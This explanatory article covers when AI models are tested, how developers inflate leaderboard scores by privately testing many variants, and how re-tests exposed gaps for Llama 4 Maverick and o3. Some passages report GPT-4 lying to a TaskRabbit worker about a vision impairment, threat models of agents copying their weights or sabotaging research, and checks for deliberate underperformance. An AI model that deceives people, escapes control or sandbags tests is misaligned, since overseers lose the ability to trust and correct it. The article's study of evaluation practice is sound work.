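# Testing AI models before and after public release: how timing affects benchmark gaming and independent audits

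## The stages at which a model can be tested, and who can test it at each

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large neural network. During training, a computer adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits the training data. Engineers do not specify the resulting abilities in advance, so developers and outsiders discover them through evaluation, which means giving the model tasks and scoring the results. They can evaluate a model during training, while only company staff use it, in the weeks before launch, on launch day, or at any time afterwards. The timing determines which version of the model testers see, whose permission they need, and whether anyone can still act on the results.

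A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers; SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming tasks. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Before release, the developer often prepares several candidate versions, called variants, which may differ in their last rounds of training. A model's release is the day it becomes generally available, through a paid interface, an app or downloadable weights. Some companies also keep snapshots, which are released versions left unchanged under a dated name so that others can test the same model months later. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those findings. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o uses "snapshots" differently, for versions at different stages of training, which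 are checkpoints in the sense used here.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff run most tests and know the model best. Everyone else who tests it is an outside evaluator, either a contractor paid by the developer or an independent party that chooses its own methods and takes no fee. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a page from about late 2023, mentions both kinds. The company had hired a contractor to look for misuse relevant to national security, and a benchmarking project at Stanford University and a nonprofit had also evaluated its models.

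The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, and never makes payment depend on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses payment but accepts free access and usage credits, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Organizations that rank models have similar ties to AI labs. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that certifies scores on hidden questions, has five AI labs among its sponsors and has appointed an academic panel to audit its process.

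Governments also run testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google.

### The five stages

| Stage | Version that exists | Who can reach it | What a finding can still change | Who gains from a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
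| Training | Unfinished checkpoints | Developer's staff, occasionally invited outsiders | Training data, safety training, the decision to continue | The teams building the model |
| Internal deployment | A capable model, perhaps without its final safeguards | Staff and the company's own AI agents, a few invited outsiders | Internal permissions, monitoring, security of the weights | Staff who want to use the model in their work |
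| Final weeks before launch | Near-final checkpoints and rival variants | Staff, contractors, invited evaluators, government institutes | Safeguards, choice of variant, launch date, the launch itself | The developer, which wants to launch on time |
| Launch day | The released version | Customers, or anyone at all if the weights are public | Mainly how buyers and the press judge the model | The developer, through sales and publicity |
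| After launch | The released version, its snapshots and updates | The public, within the terms of use | Safeguards and availability of a hosted model, but not copies of published weights | The developer, and businesses that have built on the model |

Testing a checkpoint gives the earliest warning but is the least reliable guide to the finished product, because later training changes what the model can do and what it refuses to do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) nevertheless argues for testing this early, and for forecasting a model's abilities before training it. METR says developers should at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

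The gap between internal and public deployment is "often months", according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a 2026 campaign newsletter from Secure AI Now. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and reached the public about seven months later, in March 2023. METR names three dangers in this period: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and AI agents may pursue goals nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. A test just before launch comes too late for all three, though METR still considers such tests probably necessary. Outsiders have recently begun to work at this stage. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, working out how a hostile Claude might launch a copy of itself outside the company's control.

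In the final weeks before release, the model is close to what the public will get, and the company can still postpone the launch. The American and British government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release and published their report in November, when the public could already use the model. Outside evaluators may have less than a week, and the model may keep changing while they work. The company's own testers are also rushed. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, gives the example of a test planned for ten trials in which technical faults spoil three. With everyone else ready to launch, the team reports an average over five trials instead of running the test again.

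On launch day the developer publishes its scores, usually before any outsider without special access has used the model. Readers compare those scores with earlier ones, often wrongly. The same essay describes how the settings for SWE-bench Verified have changed. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI has used a subset of 477 since its o3-mini model. Anthropic averaged over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 5 for Opus 4.7. These differences aren't necessarily dishonest, but a gap of a point or two between scores produced under different settings means very little.

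After a model is released, organizations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run public benchmarks on it under their own settings. According to the essay, people cite these results less often than the developers' own. Testing for dangers without the developer's help is rarer than this independent benchmarking. METR lists 15 of its model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The three with no company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with downloadable weights.

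### How outside testing before launch began

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than 50 took part. They included a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit; the team later became METR. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

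ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. But it never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and solved some problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task). According to OpenAI's own system card, a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release.

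The same team, then called ARC Evals, tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. At the time, it said on its website that it might one day certify companies that showed their systems were safe. In May 2024 the team, by then renamed METR, published a note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that called the GPT-4 and Claude tests informal pilots and asked readers not to regard them as audits. The team had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release.

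Even this arrangement lapsed for a while. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that leading companies would work with governments on testing models before release. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing Politico, reported that by spring 2024 only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access to a model before launch, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Consistent with this, METR's list has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024.

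Access then improved, but unevenly. That June the UK institute tested a near-final Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that this access was shallow, because Anthropic didn't say how deep it was. Google DeepMind had been the exception in 2024 but was free to change its practice, and in 2025 it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

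### Influence before launch, independence after it

This history shows the main trade-off in the timing of tests. Before release, a finding can still stop or change a launch, but the developer decides who can test the model, what they see and often what they may say about it. After release, anyone can test the model without the developer's permission, but the public is already exposed to any problems they find.

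Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, work done with a model is confidential if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. One clause exempts research results on a generally available version but expressly excludes results from other versions. An evaluator who finds a flaw in an early checkpoint may therefore need OpenAI's approval to publish it even after a later version has launched. Early access also does not guarantee influence. METR's experience with GPT-4 suggests that early findings affect a developer's decisions only if the developer has committed to act on them.

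What a developer can do about a problem found after release depends on how the model was released. A company that hosts its model can add safeguards, or end further misuse through its service by withdrawing the model, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. A test for dangerous capabilities can therefore keep a model's weights out of circulation only if it is done before they are published. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as it could by fine-tuning it for biological and cyber tasks. It asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the work, since few organizations outside the major labs could run tests on that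 scale.

### How deeply a tester can look

A tester with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may include limited fine-tuning. White-box access lets the tester examine and alter the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the source of these definitions, argues that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access also increases the amount a careless or malicious evaluator could leak.

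Even black-box access can differ greatly before and after launch. Before launch, a developer may give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the filters around the model. Members of the public who test a hosted model face refusals, filters and query limits, so they may conclude that the model lacks an ability when it is only blocked. But if the developer releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power gets white-box access, though the developer may still withhold the training data and its internal test results.

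### Ranking models and judging danger

People test models mainly to rank them on skills that customers value, such as programming, and to find out whether they could do dangerous things, such as help someone build a biological weapon or evade human control. Developers want high scores on the ranking tests and low scores on the danger tests, because a low danger score removes an obstacle to releasing the model.

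A developer can inflate a model's ranking by running many variants or trials and publishing only the best, or by training on material that contains the test questions. It can make a model look safe by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. Elicitation takes time and skill, and when it is weak, the results are reassuring even if every reported number is accurate. Charnock and colleagues point to another method, in which developers report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards switched on. The model then appears less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around the safeguards.

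An outside evaluator with too little time can make the same error by accident. To interpret a low danger score, readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried. For a high ranking score, they need to know how many attempts the developer made and which questions the model had already seen. OpenAI gave cyber and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. It also let several groups read the model's written reasoning, where they might see signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

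## Private testing before launch: how choosing among variants raises a leaderboard score

A developer that has trained several variants of a model can have the public try them under code names, then release the one that scores highest. Readers of the leaderboard see only that variant's score and can't tell how many others were tested. This practice, called selective reporting, raises scores even if every vote is honest, and basic probability theory gives the approximate size of the gain.

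The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked AI models by popular vote since May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. By the time it had collected three million votes, the site had ranked more than 400 public models and run more than 300 tests of unreleased ones, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

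### How votes become a rating

A visitor to the site types a request and receives two answers side by side from models whose names the site hides. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the names only after this choice, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking.

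Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo system in chess. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If there were only two models and one won 60 of 100 votes, the best-fitting gap would be about 70 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. With hundreds of models, the same method can rank two that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents.

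Near the top of a leaderboard, a small difference in score can change a model's rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. Under the rating formula, that is a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first.

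Each rating also contains some luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is about 347/√n points for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents. That comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes, 10 after 1,200 and 6 after 3,000.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

A fair die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5. The increase comes entirely from keeping the higher result. A developer that tests several variants and publishes the highest rating raises its score in the same way.

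Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good, with true rating μ. Each measured rating is μ plus a chance error that averages zero. Let F(x) be the probability that one measured rating is at most x. The highest of the N ratings is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N if the errors are independent. Multiplying a probability below 1 by itself makes it smaller, so the highest rating is less likely to stay below any given level than a single rating is. Its average therefore lies above μ, by the area between the two curves:

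average excess = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

This excess is greater than zero whenever there are at least two variants and any chance error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the excess equals the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends only on N, the number of variants. The factor is 0.56 for two variants and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average, enough to gain about seven places near the top of the ranking.

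Real variants are seldom identical. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. True differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, so on average about 36 points of the winner's lead are real and 9 are luck. Luck contributes less here than among identical variants because true quality largely determines which variant wins.

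| Variants tested | Excess if all are identical | Winner's lead if true ratings differ | Real part of that lead | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

*Rounded points, assuming a standard error of 10 and, in the last three columns, true ratings with a standard deviation of 20.*

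New votes after release remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If Arena discarded the private votes and started again, the winner in this example would lose 9 points on average and keep the other 36. If Arena added the new votes to the old ones, those 9 points would shrink gradually. After 1,200 private votes and 2,000 new ones, three eighths of them would remain, or about 3 points.

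The 36 points mean only that Arena's voters prefer this variant to the average one. A company that wants a model for reviewing contracts may not share that preference. The 36 points also depend on how many variants the developer could afford to train and test. A rival that tests only one variant will usually rank lower, even if its average variant is 20 points better.

Ratings may understate how clearly voters would prefer one variant to another. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the rating formula predicts. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which then settle the vote. A developer cannot see this effect directly in private tests, because every Arena battle includes at least one public model, so two unreleased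 variants never meet. Correcting for the effect barely changed the overall order of the leaderboard.

### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which brought private testing to wide attention. They drew on data from 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, which gave them an interest in the outcome but also data that outsiders lacked.

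To find the hidden variants, the researchers collected 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to name their developer. The answers attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They also attributed another 16 to Meta on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Models can misidentify their developer, so these counts are approximate, and three months of data would miss developers that tested at other times.

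Meta was about to launch its Llama 4 models, one of which entered the leaderboard in second place. The version that was ranked had been customized, as Arena acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how the other variants scored or how many votes each received. Some may have been candidates for different Llama 4 models, in which case fewer than 27 competed for the same place. The example of 27 variants above therefore shows how large the effect could be, but not how much Meta gained.

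"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. The researchers also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

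Judging by the published error margins, each identical copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four, so the experiment shows ordinary noise, which can move a model several places on the leaderboard. Chance would produce a 38-point gap between equally good variants only about 3% of the time, so most of that gap was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the two variants. Real differences of this kind also make up the larger part of the gain in the worked example.

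The paper's estimate of the gain from private testing is less reliable, because its text contains two incompatible figures. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text puts it at about 50 points from testing 20. The abstract and slides for the paper's later presentation at the NeurIPS conference give neither figure. Both figures come from a simulation whose result depends mainly on how much the authors assumed the variants differ. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires measured ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible. A 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst of the 10 would then typically be 200 points apart, though only 56 points separated the first and 20th models in Hays and colleagues' example.

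Later work supports the basic claim without relying on that simulation. Hays and colleagues showed that a developer can benefit even without private tests by entering copies of a model publicly and relying on readers to notice the highest-ranked one, which they call the "lottery ticket" effect. An extra copy also changes the competition for every other model, which can help or hurt the developer, but they proved that with enough models and votes, this effect is smaller than the benefit of another chance at a high rank. The proof applies to a model with a realistic but not certain chance of coming first on some leaderboard. They then simulated votes, treating Arena's published ratings from January 1, 2026 as the true ones. A single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialized leaderboards, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

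### Private tests as a source of training data

Private testing also gives developers data. Each variant on the site receives prompts from real users, and a developer that hosts its own model can keep those prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%.

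To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in their last round of training. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, where another AI model judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

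On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The extra training had improved the model's answers to the kinds of prompts Arena's users send, but not to exam questions. Some of the gain may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself. This is correct, and the often-quoted "112%" improvement (from 23.5% to 49.9%) is a gain on ArenaHard, not in Arena rating. But ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with Arena's, so the experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps a developer do well on Arena, though the size of the gain is unknown.

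### Arena's reply, checked against the arithmetic

LMArena mainly objected to the 100-point estimate. Its own simulation, which used real Arena data and identical variants, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formulas above give about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is reasonable. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 because its approximation is too high for small numbers of variants. The gain is larger with fewer votes. Arena now requires only 1,000, though it typically collects more, and at 1,000 votes the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high.

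LMArena also argued that the simulation did not separate real differences between models from luck. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls choosing the better of several different models "part of a benchmark's job" and treats only the luck as an error. Fresh votes shrink that error towards zero. The arithmetic supports this distinction, and a customer who shares the voters' preferences does get a better model. But the distinction also means that fresh votes cannot remove the largest advantage private testing gives a developer, which accounts for 36 of the 45 points in the worked example.

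LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, that the gap was within the expected noise, and that there was no evidence the rankings would differ. The intervals did overlap, but a few points gained by chance could still move a model up the list because, according to Hays and colleagues in March 2026, Arena did not allow tied ranks.

Publishing only the highest-rated variant also makes its confidence interval unreliable. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true rating 95% of the time and lie entirely above it 2.5% of the time. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, the chance that none of their intervals lies entirely above the true rating is 0.975^27, or about 50%. The published interval will therefore miss the true rating about half the time.

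LMArena denied favoring large companies. It wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, under rules that had been public since March 2024. The Decoder reported that LMArena told critics it tried to satisfy every request within its capacity. LMArena had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But some of Cohere's tests were part of the study, and Cohere had never tested privately before, which weakens the comparison. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. Even if every developer may submit many variants, a university with one model gains nothing from this, while a company with 27 variants can gain 20 points or more.

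Finally, LMArena pointed out that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. This keeps the leaderboard useful to people choosing a model, but it does not address the charge of selective reporting. If a developer releases one of 27 variants, the other 26 scores stay private under this rule, and readers need them to work out how much of the released variant's lead was luck.

### Possible remedies

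Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and keep every variant's result on the leaderboard permanently. Readers could then compare the winner with the other candidates. But the winner would still rank highest, and Hays and colleagues show that public copies also raise a developer's best rank. Permanent scores would also reveal a company's unreleased work to its competitors, which might lead companies to test elsewhere.

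"The Leaderboard Illusion" also proposed a strict limit on the number of variants each developer can test before launch. The limit would have to be very low to make much difference. With a standard error of 10 points, cutting the number of identical variants from 27 to 10 lowers the expected inflation of the best score only from 20 points to 15. A limit of three would lower it to about 8.

Disclosing every run would take fewer resources and let readers correct the published rating. Readers would need more than the number of variants, because they can't tell from it how much the variants really differed. With all the scores and their standard errors, they could separate true differences from measurement error. If 27 measured ratings had a standard deviation of 22.4 points and a standard error of 10, the true differences would have a standard deviation of about 20, and the best estimate of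 the winner's true lead would be 80% of its measured lead. Arena could publish the scores under code names, so developers would reveal little about the variants they rejected.

Hays and colleagues propose a different method, in which each developer ranks its own models before the public results arrive. The site then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it. For the identical copies that scored 1052 and 1069, ranking the lower-scoring copy first would give both 1052, while ranking the other first would leave the scores unchanged. Since the developer cannot know which copy will be luckier, its best score is on average the same as if it had entered only one. The method can penalize a good model if its developer ranks it below a weaker one, so they suggest overriding the developer's order once there are enough votes to show which model is better.

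The simplest protection against luck is to calculate the public rating only from votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant. Hays and colleagues note that private testing then gives no advantage from noise and can help developers rank their own variants correctly. Buyers would have to wait longer for a reliable rating. The developer would still keep the real part of its lead, including anything it gained by adapting the model to Arena's voters.

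### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena has adopted part of this last remedy. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published that May, it marked a released model's rating as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and kept the mark until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly 10 variants avoided the label, although the best of 10 identical variants would be expected to score 15 points too high if each score had a standard error of 10 points. On September 18, 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the rating of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. This rule has no 10-model threshold, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

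Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains the rules in force in late October 2026, still allows developers to test multiple variants before release. Arena gives each variant its own code name, collects at least 1,000 votes on it unless the developer withdraws it sooner, and sends the developer the results privately. It also shares users' conversations with the developer to help improve the model. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and do not require that number to be published. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the developer cannot stop the test or keep the score from being published.

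A developer can also have its model ranked shortly before general release. It must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the developer breaks these conditions. Arena's April rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already included these requirements, but the October text is stricter about what counts as public access.

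Arena has not said whether it discards the private votes when it removes the "preliminary" label. If it keeps them, some of the luck will remain in the rating after the label is gone. Arena is able to exclude earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason.

Anyone judging a new model by its Arena rating should therefore check the number of votes and whether the rating is labeled "preliminary". After 1,000 votes, luck could account for about 13 points if the developer chose among five identical variants, and about 22 if it chose among 27. The share due to luck would be smaller if the variants really differed. If a model still has the "preliminary" label and leads its nearest rival by fewer points than luck could account for, its lead may disappear as new votes come in. Arena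 could show how often this happens by publishing each model's pre-release rating alongside its rating from new votes alone.

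## Re-testing after launch: checking whether the released model matches the announced one

A launch score applies to one version of a model, run with particular settings on particular questions. After release, outsiders can repeat the test to see whether the released version does as well. In April 2025 they found that two prominent models, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3, scored far below their announced results. Each company had announced a score from a version it did not release. Re-tests can also mislead, because a tester who uses weaker settings, or whose requests fail on a busy launch day, will underrate the model.

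### Setting up a fair re-test

Companies sometimes edit their announcements, so a tester should begin by saving a dated copy. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, first published on September 3, 2026. The model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI also raised a cybersecurity score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

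The tester needs the exact version of the model. A dated name, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16, usually refers to one snapshot, while an undated name may point to whichever version the company is currently serving. For a model with downloadable weights, the host also matters, since many companies run the same weights on their own servers. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through a host called Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own service, for data security. It found that the model did equally well on public benchmarks through either service.

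Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Testers also choose how much text a model may produce, which tools it can use, and the harness (or scaffold), the software that passes it the task and carries out its actions. All of these can change a score. Epoch lets models run Python code and stops them at 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In November 2025 it raised its limit tenfold because models increasingly ran out of tokens, but it re-ran only some recent models. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives the best score at any effort level, so a tester who uses the default level should expect a lower score.

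A re-test must use the same edition of the benchmark as the announced score. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores from before that date therefore cannot be compared with later ones. Grading rules can matter as much as the questions. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". As a result, Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the larger Maverick gained one point, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

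Failed requests can lower a model's score and are easy to overlook. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and its scoring generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19%. That is unlikely on problems this hard, but reporting both scores shows readers how much the failures could have mattered.

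### Separating a real gap from chance

Models answer with some randomness, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. Suppose a model always solves 30 questions out of 100, never solves 20, and has an even chance on each of the other 50. Its score averages 55%, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.25), or 3.5 points. If the developer and the re-tester each ran the test once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points, so a 5-point gap would be weak evidence that the released model differs from the announced one. Averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation of either score from 3.5 points to 1.6.

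Repeating the runs does not help if the developer and the tester used different questions and one set was easier. Only more questions reduce that error. If both used the same questions, the tester can ignore every question on which the results agree. Let b be the number of questions that only the announced version solved and c the number that only the released version solved. The gap is then about (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors. If b is 30 and c is 7, the gap is 23/√37, or about 3.8 standard errors, far more than luck would produce. This method requires the developer's result on each question, which launch posts seldom include.

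A percentage also doesn't show how few questions it is based on. In the archived copies that Forlini compared, OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier now has 41 private problems, so these figures correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40. A re-tester who found that Astra solved 38 would have no grounds to doubt the announcement.

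Readers cannot judge whether a change in score is more than chance variation without knowing the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card did not state how many questions were in the hallucination test. A change from 4.2% to 2% would be nearly three standard errors with 1,000 questions per run, but less than one with 100.

### Llama 4 Maverick

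Meta announced Llama 4 on April 5, 2025, after privately testing as many as 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, which ranked second. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. The Decoder reported on April 12 that it placed 32nd after LMArena added it to the site.

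Chance is a poor explanation for a fall of 30 places, even though ratings on Arena lie close together. If the ratings were spaced as in Hays and colleagues' example, where 56 points separate first and 20th place, the two versions of Maverick were more than 56 points apart. With 2,000 votes on each, that gap is at least five standard errors.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The experimental version's answers were longer than other models', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell from second to fifth under LMArena's "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting, so these two features seem to explain only a small part of the drop to 32nd. In the statement Willison quoted, LMArena faulted Meta for not making the customization clearer and said it was updating its policies.

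Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave another explanation for the mixed results people were getting with Llama 4. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that hosts would need several days to get them running properly. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Faulty hosting may well have lowered some scores outside Arena, so launch-week tests are worth repeating a few weeks later. The two entries on Arena, however, were different models.

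Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A buyer reading a launch table should therefore check that every row refers to the same version. Meta's announcement included the words "experimental chat version", but readers had to notice them and understand that they meant a model nobody could download.

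### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, keeps 100 of the puzzles for testing commercial models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test an unreleased version of o3, and the two announced the results at a public event. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

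| Version | Setting | Score | Unanswered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% | None reported |
| December 2024 preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | None reported |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% | None reported |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 53% | 7, marked wrong |
| Released o3 | High effort | Excluded | 63 |

At medium effort, the released model scored 23 points below the cheaper preview run. That gap is 3.4 standard errors even if the two sets of results are treated as independent. If the released model had solved all seven missing tasks, the gap would still be 16 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

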